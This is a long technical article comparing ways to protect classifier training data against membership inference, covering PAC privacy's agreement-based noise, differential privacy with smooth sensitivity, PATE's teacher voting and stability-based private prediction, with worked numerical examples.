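# Why stable models leak less: agreement between models trained on different subsets, and the noise that privacy needs

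## First view: measure the disagreement and add noise to match

The answers of a machine-learning model can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Researchers call an attempt to guess this from the answers membership inference. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, for example, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns the diagnosis. The data holder, or curator, can make such guesses harder by adding random noise to the answers, but the noise also makes the answers less accurate.

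Models trained on different parts of the same data often give the same answer, and such an answer says little about which part the curator used. There are three views of how far the curator can rely on this agreement to reduce the noise. One is that measuring the agreement is enough. Another counts agreement only when the curator can prove that the answer would survive changes to individual records. The third warns that models can agree on average and still expose the most unusual records.

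The first view is the most optimistic. It holds that the curator can measure agreement between models and use it to limit the noise that privacy needs. The curator trains many models on different random subsets of one pool of records. For each input that a user sends, the curator measures how far the models' predictions differ and adds random noise in proportion. When the models all agree, the curator adds no noise, because an answer that every model would have given cannot reveal which subset produced it.

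The framework behind this practice is PAC privacy, short for "probably approximately correct", a term borrowed from learning theory. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023), presented at the CRYPTO conference, proposed it as an alternative to differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any one record hardly alters the probability of any output. Differential privacy ties the noise to sensitivity, the largest change that one record could cause in the output, whatever the rest of the data. Computing sensitivity is NP-hard in general, and nobody has a tight value for neural networks. PAC privacy replaces this worst-case value with a measured one. It runs the procedure on many subsets and sets the noise according to how much the outputs vary, so nobody has to prove anything about how the procedure works inside.

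### A guessing game

The definition describes a game in which a user draws a dataset X from a distribution D, runs a procedure M on it, and gives the output M(X) to an attacker. The attacker knows D and M, has unlimited computing power, and returns a guess at X. A success rule ρ determines whether the guess is good enough. M is (δ, ρ, D)-PAC private if no attacker can win with probability 1 − δ or higher.

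ρ specifies the particular threat. If the threat is reconstruction of a numerical record, ρ can count any guess within a certain distance as a win. For membership inference, the attack that matters most here, X is a subset of the pool, D is the rule for sampling it, and the attacker wins by correctly telling whether a given record is in the subset. Xiao and Devadas describe a server that holds the medical records of N patients, includes each record with probability one half, and answers a query from the included records. The attacker may hold all N records but still has to find out which ones the server included. A later section works out the drawback of assuming that the attacker knows this much.

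An attacker who sees no output can still sometimes guess correctly. With a fair coin for each record, a blind guess about one patient is right half the time. The leak is therefore the improvement over a blind guess, so the definition needs a second number, 1 − δ₀, for the best success rate an attacker can reach from D alone. Differential privacy has no such number. It compares the outputs of two neighbouring datasets but doesn't measure how hard either dataset would be to guess without seeing an output, which is one reason Xiao and Devadas give for wanting a new definition.

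### One quantity that caps every attack

Checking every conceivable attacker is hopeless, so the framework needs a quantity that caps them all. That quantity is the mutual information between the secret and the output, I(X; M(X)): how much, on average, seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the secret. It is zero when the output is independent of the secret. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats. Xiao and Devadas prove that for any attacker and any success rule

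(1 − δ) · log[(1 − δ)/(1 − δ₀)] + δ · log[δ/δ₀] ≤ I(X; M(X)).

The left side measures how far the attacker's real success rate is from the blind one. It is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between two weighted coins whose chances of heads are these two success rates.

The proof compares two situations. In one, the attacker sees the true output M(X). In the other, the attacker sees an output computed from an independent draw of the data, which carries no information about X, so no attacker can beat a blind guess. The mutual information between X and M(X) is the KL divergence between the joint distributions of data and output in these two situations. Post-processing cannot increase this divergence, and deciding whether the attacker wins is a form of post-processing, so the mutual information limits how much the win rates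 can differ.

The inequality limits how often an attacker can guess membership correctly when the blind rate is 50%. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) applies the framework to trained classifiers and calculates several of these limits. The curator sets a budget, the most mutual information that the released answers may leak. A budget of 2⁻² nats caps the attacker's success rate at 83.78%, 2⁻¹⁰ nats at 52.21%, and 2⁻³² nats at about 50.001%. A simpler bound limits the gain over the blind guess to the square root of half the mutual information, so halving the attacker's possible gain requires the curator to cut the budget by three quarters.

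The same budget covers attacks the curator never thought of. Suppose an attacker tries to pick a record's true value from a hundred equally likely candidates, so a blind guess succeeds 1% of the time. In a worked example by Xiao and Devadas, a leak of one nat raises that rate to at most 36%. The curator computes the mutual information once, then derives a limit for each attack from the success rate of a blind guess.

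Mutual information here refers to the whole training subset, while a patient cares about one record. The chain rule connects the two: the information an output gives about the subset equals the information it gives about record i, plus the information it gives about all the other records once record i is known. Neither part can be negative, so the output cannot reveal more about one record than about the subset. An attacker who learns little about which subset the curator used therefore learns little about whether any one person's record was in it.

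This argument is safe, but it leads the curator to add somewhat more noise than necessary, because the noise hides the entire subset even when the only concern is one patient at a time. Xiao and Devadas point out that bounding the leak about a single record directly could give tighter results. But the other records would then count as part of the procedure's randomness, which makes good bounds harder to find. For most purposes, practical methods therefore bound the leak about the whole subset.

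### How much noise, and in which directions

Without noise, even a harmless-looking statistic can leak its entire input. Xiao and Devadas give the example of an average over a random subset of a pool of records. If every subset has a different mean, even if only in the tenth decimal place, an attacker with unlimited computing power can identify the subset from the published mean, however many records went into it. A larger pool makes this worse because there are more subsets to tell apart.

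Gaussian noise blurs such differences, and it also makes the leak easy to bound. Take an output that is a single number, with variance λ across the possible subsets, and add noise of variance σ². The mutual information between subset and noisy output equals the entropy of the noisy output minus the entropy of the noise. The curator knows the second term exactly. The first depends on the unknown shape of the model's outputs, but among all distributions with the same variance the Gaussian has the largest entropy. Putting a Gaussian in its place can only overstate the leak, and the difference then comes to

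½ · log(1 + λ/σ²).

To use this formula, the curator needs to know only how much the model's output varies from subset to subset, as measured by its variance, and not the model's architecture or how it was trained. Since log(1 + x) never exceeds x, the leak is also at most λ/(2σ²), so choosing σ² = λ/(2B) keeps it within a budget of B nats.

A prediction is usually a vector, with one entry for each class. The curator then computes the covariance matrix of the outputs across subsets and finds its eigenvectors, the directions in which the outputs vary without correlation. Each direction i has an eigenvalue λ_i, the variance along it. The leaks in the separate directions add up, so the constraint becomes ½ · Σ λ_i/σ_i² = B. Many allocations of noise satisfy it. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, who are critics of the method, set out the derivation most clearly: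 minimise the total noise, Σ σ_i², under this constraint, and the noise variance in direction i comes out as

σ_i² = √λ_i · Σ_j √λ_j / (2B).

Suppose the outputs vary in two directions, with variances 0.16 and 0.01, and the budget is half a nat. The square roots are 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, so the rule gives noise variances of 0.2 and 0.05, a total of 0.25. For the same guarantee, equal noise in both directions would need a variance of 0.17 in each, a total of 0.34.

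The noise added in each direction depends on its eigenvalue λ. Where all the models agree, λ = 0 and no noise is added, whatever the privacy budget. The total noise also depends on the number of directions in which the outputs vary, not on the length of the output vector. If a classifier has a thousand classes but its models differ only in how they divide probability between two of them, all the noise falls along one line. Anything that shrinks the eigenvalues, such as regularisation, also reduces the noise.

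A real pool has too many possible subsets to train a model on each, so the general algorithm of Xiao and Devadas estimates the covariance from a limited number of random draws. Even if all the sampled models agree, a model trained on an unsampled subset might differ. The algorithm therefore adds a small safety term to every estimated eigenvalue, so even a direction with no observed variation gets a little noise. To drop the noise entirely, the curator must be certain that the models agree across every subset that could be the secret, which requires a short list of candidates.

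### One hundred and twenty-eight models and two labels

Zhu and colleagues make such a list. They form 128 subsets of the pool, place each record in 64 of them at random, and pick one subset at random as the secret. An informed attacker who guesses whether a record is in the secret subset before seeing any output is therefore right exactly 50% of the time. The researchers train one model on each subset in advance and fix the random seeds, so the only thing the attacker does not know is which subset was picked. When a query arrives, the curator runs all 128 models, computes the exact covariance of their outputs, adds noise to the secret model's output according to the rule, and releases the class with the highest noisy value.

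The answer always comes from the one secret model, whatever the majority predicts, and the other 127 models are used only to set the noise. The 128 predictions are called votes for convenience. In the definition, M is "train on this subset, then predict this input", and the votes are what M would have returned for each possible secret.

With hard labels, each model's prediction is a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere. The covariance of these vectors is diag(π) − ππᵀ, where π is the list of vote shares. For two labels with shares p and 1 − p, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 2p(1 − p), and its eigenvector lies along the line joining the two labels. With a budget of b for the answer, the noise variance along that line is p(1 − p)/b. The two labels are √2 apart, and the released label changes when the noise moves the vector past the midpoint. For noise with standard deviation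 σ, this happens with probability Φ(−1/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Vote | Noise (standard deviation) at b = 2⁻⁸ | Changed label at b = 2⁻⁴ | Changed label at b = 2⁻⁸ | Changed label at b = 2⁻³² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128–0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 127–1 | 1.4 | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 120–8 | 3.9 | 23% | 43% | 50% |
| 64–64 | 8.0 | 36% | 46% | 50% |

The required noise jumps between the first two rows. With only one model in 128 disagreeing, the curator must already corrupt almost a third of the answers to meet a budget of 2⁻⁸. The curator needs this much noise because, without any, an attacker who saw the dissenting label would learn the secret subset, and with it the membership of every record in the pool. That label would appear for only one in 128 draws of the secret, but the average leak would still be 0.046 nats, about twelve times the budget of 0.0039.

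How much a large majority helps depends on the budget. At 2⁻⁴, the secret model's label survives the noise 98% of the time when the vote is 127–1 and 64% of the time when it is evenly split. At 2⁻⁸, that gap narrows to 15 percentage points. At 2⁻³², the setting that Zhu and colleagues use to serve very large numbers of queries, the gap is practically zero. With a single dissenter, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 5,770, while the distance between the labels is 1.4, so the released label matches the secret model's label in about 50.005% of cases. Near-agreement is practically no help on such a budget. Only inputs on which all 128 models agree keep their answers, so the useful statistic is the share of such inputs, which the average level of agreement can badly misstate.

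With more than two classes, the noise can do only limited damage on disputed inputs. It lies only along directions that separate labels with at least one vote, so labels without votes stay at exactly zero. The entries for the labels with votes still add up to 1, so at least one of them stays above zero. If some models label an image as a cat and others as a dog, the output will be cat or dog, never ship. At the tightest privacy budgets, the output is close to a random choice among the disputed labels.

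### Why the curator releases labels and not scores

Classifiers normally compute a score for every class, which is more informative than a label alone, but the extra detail harms this method. Two models that agree on the label will still have slightly different scores, so the variance across subsets never reaches zero. The rule divides that variance by the budget, so the noise grows past any margin as the budget shrinks. If the models output only hard labels and all agree, the variance is zero and the rule adds no noise at any budget.

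An invented example shows how fast this happens. Suppose all 128 models favour the same one of two classes with a score of about 0.99, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 across models. At b = 2⁻⁸ the rule gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.16, which practically never changes the label. At 2⁻¹² the noise rises to 0.64 and changes the label 14% of the time. At 2⁻³² it reaches 655, and either class is about equally likely to be the label even though every model agreed. With hard labels, the same input would need no noise at any of these budgets.

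Zhu and colleagues ran the comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using an image network with 36.5 million parameters. They added noise to either the scores or the hard-label vector, then released the top class.

| Budget per answer | Accuracy with noise on scores | Accuracy with noise on hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 95.80% | 95.80% |
| 2⁻⁴ | 95.79% | 95.71% |
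| 2⁻⁸ | 93.80% | 93.52% |
| 2⁻¹² | 45.73% | 88.35% |
| 2⁻³² | 33.41% | 87.79% |

The scores are slightly more accurate than the hard labels at the two loosest budgets, where the noise is still small and a confident score stays far from the decision boundary. Between 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻¹², the accuracy of the scores collapses, while the hard labels lose about five points and then level off. This levelling is expected from the vote table, because once the label for every disputed input is a random choice among the disputed labels, a smaller budget doesn't reduce accuracy any further.

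The contrast is sharper on tasks with two classes, which also allow a rough count of the unanimous inputs. On IMDb film reviews at 2⁻³², noisy scores reach 50.04%, no better than chance, and noisy hard labels reach 69.10%. The noise makes the labels on disputed reviews random, so the 19 points above chance must come from reviews on which the models were unanimous. Even if every unanimous label was correct, the models must have agreed on at least 38% of the reviews. Without noise, the secret model is right on 85.13% of them, so a large part of its correct answers are on reviews where at least one other model dissents, and the method cannot use those answers.

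Hard labels can thus create exact agreement by discarding detail. The models still differ as much as before, but the curator no longer reports those differences. Users therefore lose the confidence scores, which matter when they have to decide how far to trust a prediction.

### The objection that the bound is loose

The noise rule is safe because it treats the noisy output as if it were Gaussian. *Residual-PAC Privacy*, the USENIX Security 2026 version of Zhang and Vorobeychik's work, proves that the resulting bound exceeds the true mutual information by exactly the KL divergence between the real distribution of the noisy output and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. The excess is zero only if the output was already Gaussian before the noise was added. Votes for one of two labels are far from Gaussian because they take only two values. The rule loosens the bound further, though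 by less, when it replaces log(1 + x) with x.

For example, the rule adds unnecessary noise to the 127–1 vote. Publishing that label without noise would leak 0.046 nats, which is within a budget of 2⁻⁴ (0.0625) nats. The rule still adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, which changes the label 2% of the time.

Zhang and Vorobeychik also conclude that two procedures with the same nominal budget can leak different amounts, because the excess varies with the shape of the output and the amount of noise. A curator could even raise the budget and leak less, if the excess grows faster than the budget. The nominal budget is still a valid upper limit on the leak, but it is a poor guide to which of two systems leaks less.

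Their first remedy keeps the noise the same. The curator estimates how far the noisy output is from Gaussian, deliberately erring on the low side, and subtracts this estimate from the recorded leak. This frees privacy budget for later answers but doesn't make the current answer more accurate, because the correction comes after the noise is added.

The second remedy changes how the curator chooses the noise. Residual-PAC privacy measures the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the release, whereas PAC privacy measures the amount that the release removes. When the secret has finite entropy, the two add up to a fixed total, so guaranteeing a minimum of remaining uncertainty also limits how much the release can remove. In practice, the curator can estimate the remaining uncertainty by training an attacker. Zhang and Vorobeychik set this up as a game in which one side picks a noise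 distribution, not necessarily Gaussian, and the other trains a decoder to recover the secret from the noisy output. The decoder's average error, on a logarithmic scale, estimates the remaining uncertainty. The first side adjusts the noise over repeated rounds until this estimate meets the target with as little noise as possible. In theory, with a perfect decoder and a free choice of noise, this method uses exactly the allowed privacy budget and needs strictly less noise than the Gaussian rule whenever the output is not Gaussian.

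Their experiments support this. On two image sets with ten and a hundred classes, on handwritten digits and on news articles, the new method kept higher accuracy than the Gaussian rule at equal budgets and used less noise. It also needed the least noise to release the mean of a random half of a small dataset, including when compared with differential privacy at equal protection against membership inference. However, the classification tests added noise to the scores of one already trained network for each dataset, so they did not test hard labels from models trained on different subsets, which is the case where agreement between models reduces the noise needed.

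The Gaussian rule errs towards too much noise, but this remedy can lead the curator to add too little. A badly trained decoder makes more mistakes than the best possible attacker would, so the remaining uncertainty looks larger than it is. Zhang and Vorobeychik analyse this error in the extended version of the paper, but a curator who relies on the method has to trust the training of a neural network, whereas the Gaussian rule needed only a covariance matrix.

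For hard labels on tight budgets, the remedy can recover little. When the noise is much wider than the spread of the outputs, the noisy output is close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of the original outputs. In the 127–1 vote at 2⁻⁸, the noisy vector leaks about 0.00388 nats of the 0.00391 budget, or more than 99%. Zhang and Vorobeychik also show that, under certain conditions, their method can keep the noise in directions that leave the predicted class unchanged. Scores may have such directions, but a hard-label vector varies only between labels, so any noise that hides the variation risks changing the label.

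There is also slack because the budget covers the whole noisy vector, while the curator releases only its top class. In the same 127–1 case, that class leaks about 0.0024 nats, roughly three fifths of the budget. If the curator skipped the Gaussian noise and instead flipped the label at random just often enough to use the full budget, 26% of the labels would change, compared with 31% under the rule. At a budget of 2⁻³², random flipping barely helps, since the flip rate for a single dissenter is still 49.99%.

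## Second view: assume the worst case and count agreement only when it is certified

Under the first view, the amount of noise depends on the data, so anyone who can tell how noisy an answer is may learn something about the records. Researchers in differential privacy met this problem long before PAC privacy appeared, and they set stricter conditions. They let agreement reduce the noise only when the curator can prove that the answer would survive changes to individual records, and only when the amount of noise is itself safe to reveal.

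They hold every method to one inequality. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(y) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, swapping one person's record for any other can make an output at most 10.5% more likely. This bound doesn't depend on a probability distribution over the data, so it covers every record in every dataset, however unusual. It also holds against an attacker who already knows every other record. PAC privacy gives a weaker guarantee because it averages over a random draw of the training subset.

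### How a median gives its data away

The simplest private method adds Laplace noise, a random amount with a sharp peak at zero, on a scale of sensitivity divided by ε. For a median, this is far too much noise. If values can lie anywhere between 0 and 100, some dataset exists in which one record moves the median from 0 to 100, so the noise must be at least as wide as the whole range. In most real datasets, changing one record moves the median only as far as the next value. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011; first version 2007) calls this smaller quantity local sensitivity, the largest change in the result that one record can cause, given the dataset the curator actually holds.

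Setting the noise by local sensitivity does not protect privacy, as they show with the median. Suppose four of five people owe nothing and the fifth owes 100. The median debt is 0, and changing one person's debt cannot move it, so the curator publishes exactly 0. Now suppose two of the five owe 100. The median is still 0, but one more debtor would move it to 100, so the curator adds wide noise. Anyone who sees an answer other than 0 knows that there are two debtors, not one. Such an answer has probability zero on the first dataset and close to one on its neighbour, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities.

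A PAC-private curator avoids this problem because it only has to hide which subset was chosen. In the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, the noise depends on the votes of all 128 models, so it is the same whichever subset is secret. The noise still depends on the pool, and a later section discusses what it can reveal about the people in the pool.

### Smoothing the noise level

Nissim and colleagues repair the method by making the noise level change slowly from one dataset to the next. They replace local sensitivity, LS, with smooth sensitivity:

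S*(x) = max over all datasets y of LS(y) · e^(−β·d(x, y)),

where d(x, y) is the number of records in which x and y differ. The curator considers every possible dataset, however unlikely, and discounts its local sensitivity by a factor of e^(−β) for each record that would have to change to reach it.

S* is never smaller than the local sensitivity, so noise scaled to it is always large enough for the effect of one record. It also differs by a factor of at most e^β between neighbouring datasets, because a dataset k changes away from one is at most k + 1 changes away from the other. Nissim and colleagues prove that no smaller function has both properties. For a single number, Laplace noise of scale 2S*(x)/ε gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if β is at most ε/(2 ln(2/δ)).

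This helps little with five people, because the dataset with one debtor is a single change away from the sensitive one and gets almost the same noise. It helps much more with larger groups. Suppose 900 of 1,001 people owe nothing and the rest owe 100. Another 399 people would have to fall into debt before one more could move the median. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise scale is about 0.0002, compared with 100 for noise based on the worst case. The noise also shrinks when the values are spread out. For 10,000 values spaced evenly between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1, its scale falls from 10 to about 0.01.

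Unlike the first view, which adds no noise to a unanimous answer, smooth sensitivity always adds some, because some distant dataset always has a sensitive median.

### Running the analysis on many subsets

For many functions, nobody knows how to compute smooth sensitivity efficiently. Nissim and colleagues constructed one whose local sensitivity depends on whether a logical formula has a solution, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. They also considered the practical case of finding cluster centres. Moving one point can shift the best centres a long way in a badly clustered dataset but hardly at all in a well-clustered one, and they had no efficient way to bound the shift.

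Their alternative, called sample-and-aggregate, treats the analysis as a black box:

1. The curator draws m random subsets, each containing one m-th of the records, and runs the analysis on each.
2. An aggregation function combines the m results into one.
3. The curator adds noise according to the smooth sensitivity of the aggregation function, which is known whatever the analysis does.

If the results are single numbers, the curator uses their median as the aggregate. For results such as sets of cluster centres, the curator draws a ball around each result, just large enough to contain slightly more than half of all the results, and picks the result with the smallest ball.

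The privacy comes from the fact that, with high probability, no record appears in more than √m of the subsets, so changing one record alters at most √m results. If at least two thirds of the results lie within a ball of radius r, altering that many cannot move the aggregate far. The noise is then proportional to r, apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as √m grows. In 2007, sixteen years before PAC privacy, agreement between runs on different subsets therefore already reduced the noise under full differential privacy, without any assumption about the analysis.

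### Testing the margin before answering

A curator can't add a little noise to a classifier's label, because the label isn't a number. *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments* (Smith and Thakurta, 2013) addresses a similar problem, choosing one statistical model from a long list. Its algorithms release the correct choice, without adding noise to it, whenever that choice is stable.

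The underlying idea is called distance to instability. The curator finds the largest number of records that could be changed in any way without changing the answer. This margin depends on the private data, but one record can alter it by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough to protect it. If the noisy margin exceeds ln(1/δ)/ε, the curator releases the exact answer. Otherwise, the curator refuses to answer.

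This is private whether or not two neighbouring datasets have the same answer. If their answers differ, both have a margin of 0, so the curator releases an answer only if the noise alone exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability δ/2. If their answers are the same, only the result of the test could distinguish them, and the noise on the margin makes that result differentially private.

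The margin is easy to count when models vote. Suppose 250 models, trained on separate parts of the data, vote on a label. Changing one record can switch at most one vote. A 250–0 vote has a margin of 124, and a 130–120 vote has a margin of 4. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the threshold is 13.8, so the unanimous label is practically certain to pass, while the 130–120 label passes less than once in ten thousand attempts.

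Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta applied this reasoning to long series of predictions in 2018. According to Dwork and Feldman's *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (2018), if the learning algorithm errs on a share α of inputs, the ε for m answers grows roughly as √(mα), rather than as √m under ordinary accounting. At an error rate of 1%, ten thousand answers therefore need about the same ε as a hundred would under ordinary accounting, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The result holds for inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the training data, but a hostile user can choose other inputs. Dwork and Feldman also mention an earlier attempt to use near-consensus, a 2014 project on predicting clicks that ended when its Silicon Valley laboratory closed.

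### Teachers that never share a record

The best-known system of this kind is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot, Abadi and colleagues described in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). PATE splits the sensitive data into disjoint parts and trains one model, a teacher, on each. For a new input, it counts the teachers' votes for each class, adds Laplace noise to every count and releases the class with the highest noisy count.

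Every answer can leak some information about the private data, so the teachers answer only a fixed number of queries. The queries are public, unlabelled examples, and the noisy answers become training labels for a new model, the student. Users can then query the student as often as they like without further privacy loss, because nothing computed from the noisy labels can reveal more about the private data than the labels themselves do. This holds even if an attacker can inspect the student's parameters. The design requires public data similar to the private data.

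It also requires many teachers, since each vote must be small relative to the noise. On MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit dataset, each teacher was trained on 1/250 of the data and on average classified 83.86% of test images correctly, compared with 99.18% for a network trained on all of it. The noisy majority vote recovered much of this loss, with an accuracy of 93.18%.

Ordinary accounting gives ε ≈ 5.80 for the student's 100 labels. Papernot and colleagues reduce this to 2.04 with a theorem that uses the actual votes. Let q be the probability that the noisy vote produces any label other than the most likely one. If q is tiny on the real data, the general guarantee keeps it small on every neighbouring dataset. The noisy vote then produces the same label on both datasets almost every time, and only the rare exceptions can reveal which dataset the curator holds, so the privacy loss approaches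 zero as q does. For a thousand labels on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the theorem lowers ε from about 26 to 8.19.

Two years later, *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) replaced the Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values. When two classes' counts differ by g, noise of standard deviation σ on each count changes the label with probability ½ · erfc(g/(2σ)), where erfc is the complementary error function. The paper measures privacy loss with Rényi differential privacy, a variant that measures how far apart the output distributions of two neighbouring datasets are. The measure has an order λ, and a higher order gives more weight to rare but revealing outputs. Losses at the same order add up over queries, and adding ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1) to the total converts it to an ordinary ε.

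The table applies their formulas to 250 teachers, noise of standard deviation 40 on each count and order 14.

| Vote | Chance of a changed label | Privacy cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 250–0 | 0.0005% | 0.000004 |
| 200–50 | 0.4% | 0.0016 |
| 150–100 | 19% | 0.00875 |
| 130–120 | 43% | 0.00875 |

When the vote is unanimous, the noise changes the label about five times in a million, and the bound on privacy loss is roughly two thousand times smaller than the worst-case bound of λ/σ² = 0.00875. For the two closest votes, the theorem does not improve on the worst-case bound, so the curator must count the full 0.00875 for a label that may well be wrong.

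PATE tolerates near-agreement far better than the PAC-private curator of the first view. It releases the majority's label, so a single dissenter among the 250 models raises the chance of a changed label only from five to six in a million. The PAC-private curator releases the label of one secret model, which may be the dissenter, so at a budget of 2⁻⁸ nats it had to corrupt 31% of its answers when the vote was 127–1.

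### Refusing the expensive questions

Since disputed answers cause high privacy loss and are unreliable, the 2018 version of PATE tries to avoid giving them. The curator adds noise to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold. If it passes, the teachers answer with less noise, and if it fails, the student discards the example.

The check must also be private, which makes it imprecise. On MNIST, the threshold was 200 of 250 votes, and the noise added to the check had a standard deviation of 150 votes. A unanimous vote passes only 63% of the time, while a 130–120 vote passes 32% of the time. However, the check adds only about one twenty-eighth of the full privacy loss of an answer, and it favours queries with strong agreement.

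Papernot and colleagues compared the two versions on digits, house numbers, census records (Adult), and images of 150 printed symbols with many wrong labels (Glyph). For Glyph, they trained 5,000 teachers on 65 million images.

| Task | Laplace noise, no check | Gaussian noise with check | Model without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.0% at ε = 2.04 | 98.5% at ε = 1.97 | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 90.7% at ε = 8.19 | 91.6% at ε = 4.96 | 92.8% |
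| Adult | 83.0% at ε = 2.66 | 83.7% at ε = 1.90 | 85.0% |
| Glyph | 72.4% at ε = 4.3 | 75.5% at ε = 2.03 | 82.2% |

A further variant skips examples on which the student already agrees with the teachers. On Glyph it reached 73.2% accuracy at ε = 0.837. These are early results from small image networks and simple tabular data, but they show that strong agreement could make useful labels possible under a worst-case definition of privacy. The loss in accuracy was largest on Glyph. Papernot and colleagues suspect that its rare classes need more queries and that its mislabelled images are outliers that split the teachers' votes.

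The curator computed the ε values in this table from the teachers' votes, so they depend on the private data, and publishing them exactly could leak information in the same way as the noise on the median. The 2016 paper acknowledges this but still reports the exact values. The 2018 paper treats ε as a private statistic and adds noise scaled to its smooth sensitivity.

One changed record may alter its teacher's vote on every query, so the total privacy loss could shift by many times the largest possible loss from one answer. The curator therefore cannot use that largest loss as the sensitivity of the total. Smooth sensitivity is much smaller when most votes have wide margins. For MNIST the publishable figure is 2.52, give or take 0.385, compared with 2.00 before this step. The 2.52 is the sum of 1.18 for the answers, 0.52 for releasing the total privacy loss and 0.82 for the conversion to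 ε. For the most private Glyph student, the figure rises from 0.837 to 1.00. Papernot and colleagues chose some settings with full access to the data, so even these figures are somewhat optimistic.

### A proof that consensus protects each record

PATE's theorem shows that an upper bound on the leak falls as agreement grows, but not whether the leak itself always falls. *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2020) settles that question for a different measure, maximal leakage. The paper assumes an attacker who knows every training record except one, and therefore every teacher's vote except one. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the released label can improve the attacker's chance of guessing any fact about the missing record.

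For an attacker who knows the other votes v, the leakage comes to

log Σ_j Pr(label j is released, given v plus one vote for j).

Each term is the probability that class j would have if the unknown teacher voted for it. When the other votes are evenly split, the unknown vote can noticeably raise the probability of whichever class it goes to, so the sum is well above 1. When the other teachers all agree, one more vote barely changes the probabilities, so the sum stays near 1 and its logarithm near 0.

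Saeidian and colleagues prove that the leakage never rises when the votes become more concentrated. One set of votes is more concentrated than another if its largest count is at least as large, its two largest counts together are at least as large, and so on. Some pairs, such as 4–4–1 and 5–2–2, cannot be ranked this way. The proof covers any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, including Laplace and Gaussian noise.

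In one of their examples, with four classes, Laplace noise of scale 10 and known votes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the leakage is 0.085, so the label can improve the attacker's guess by a factor of at most 1.09. With known votes of 90, 5, 5 and 0, the leakage is at most 0.00105, a factor of about 1.001. Maximal leakage gives a weaker guarantee than ε, because it adds up over the possible labels and doesn't limit what each one can reveal. But like differential privacy, it measures the leak about a single record.

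### What the worst case ignores

Both analyses of PATE, and the one by Saeidian and colleagues, assume that changing one record could alter the teacher trained on it in any way. Saeidian and colleagues give the extreme example of a teacher whose vote depends on that record alone. All of PATE's protection therefore comes from agreement between models. Stability within each model does not count toward it, even if training is so stable that changing one record would almost never change a vote.

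This worst-case assumption is why the teachers must not share records. If a changed record could alter every model trained on it in any way, it could switch 64 of the 128 votes in the scheme of Zhu and colleagues and turn a unanimous vote into a tie. A worst-case analysis therefore can't guarantee that even a unanimous result would stay the same. Separating the data solves this problem but greatly reduces accuracy, because each PATE teacher trains on one 250th of the data, while each PAC-private model trains on half.

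Because the analysis assumes the worst case, the curator doesn't need to know how the teachers learn, so PATE works with neural networks, random forests or any other classifier. Papernot and colleagues call their analysis conservative and expect that stronger guarantees may be possible for particular learning algorithms.

### Learners with proven stability

Dwork and Feldman (2018) supply such guarantees. They define private prediction as requiring the released prediction on every input to be differentially private with respect to the training data, while the model stays hidden. They call a learning algorithm uniformly prediction-stable at rate γ if changing any one record, in any dataset, moves the prediction on any input by at most γ. This worst-case stability rate bounds the sensitivity of a prediction, so adding Laplace noise of scale γ/ε makes the prediction private without an ensemble.

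The curator can still lower the rate from γ to γ/r by training r models on disjoint subsets and averaging their predictions, because each record then affects only one of the r predictions. This approach benefits from both the stability of each model and the averaging across models, whereas PATE uses only the votes.

The gain is clearest in convex regression, where the training loss has no misleading local minima and stability is provable. Dwork and Feldman show that private predictions with excess error α need on the order of 1/(εα²) examples, however many parameters the model has. Releasing the whole model with pure ε-differential privacy takes about d/(εα²) examples for d parameters, because the curator has to hide d numbers instead of the one number in a single prediction.

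In classification, the number of models needed depends on how much they agree. If some rule in the class fits the data perfectly, accurate models must agree on most inputs, and 6 ln(4/α)/ε models are enough. For an error α of 1% and ε = 1, that is 36 models. If no rule fits perfectly, the models may disagree on most inputs, and the general method needs 1/(αε) models, or 100 in the same example. Dwork and Feldman prove that the number of examples used in the first case is close to the minimum for any method, but their results left a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds in the second.

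Dagan and Feldman narrowed it in *PAC Learning with Stable and Private Predictions* (2020). For rules of complexity d, the earlier method needed about d/(α³ε) examples. Theirs needs about d/(α²ε), which is a hundred times fewer at α = 1%. A second algorithm needs about d²/(αε) + d/α², which is better when d is small and the target error is low. These theorems show how much data suffices, but they don't establish that an ordinary neural network is stable.

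Hard labels reduce the noise needed under the first view, but they are a disadvantage under this one. In the worst case, changing one record can flip a hard label completely, so its rate γ is 1, the highest possible. A score needs little noise if its rate is proven to be small.

### Certifying one trained network

Neural networks rarely come with such proofs, because their training is not convex. Recent work instead computes a certificate for a specific network and dataset. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) bounds how far a prediction could move if some of the training records were different, then uses these bounds in the smooth sensitivity method of Nissim and colleagues.

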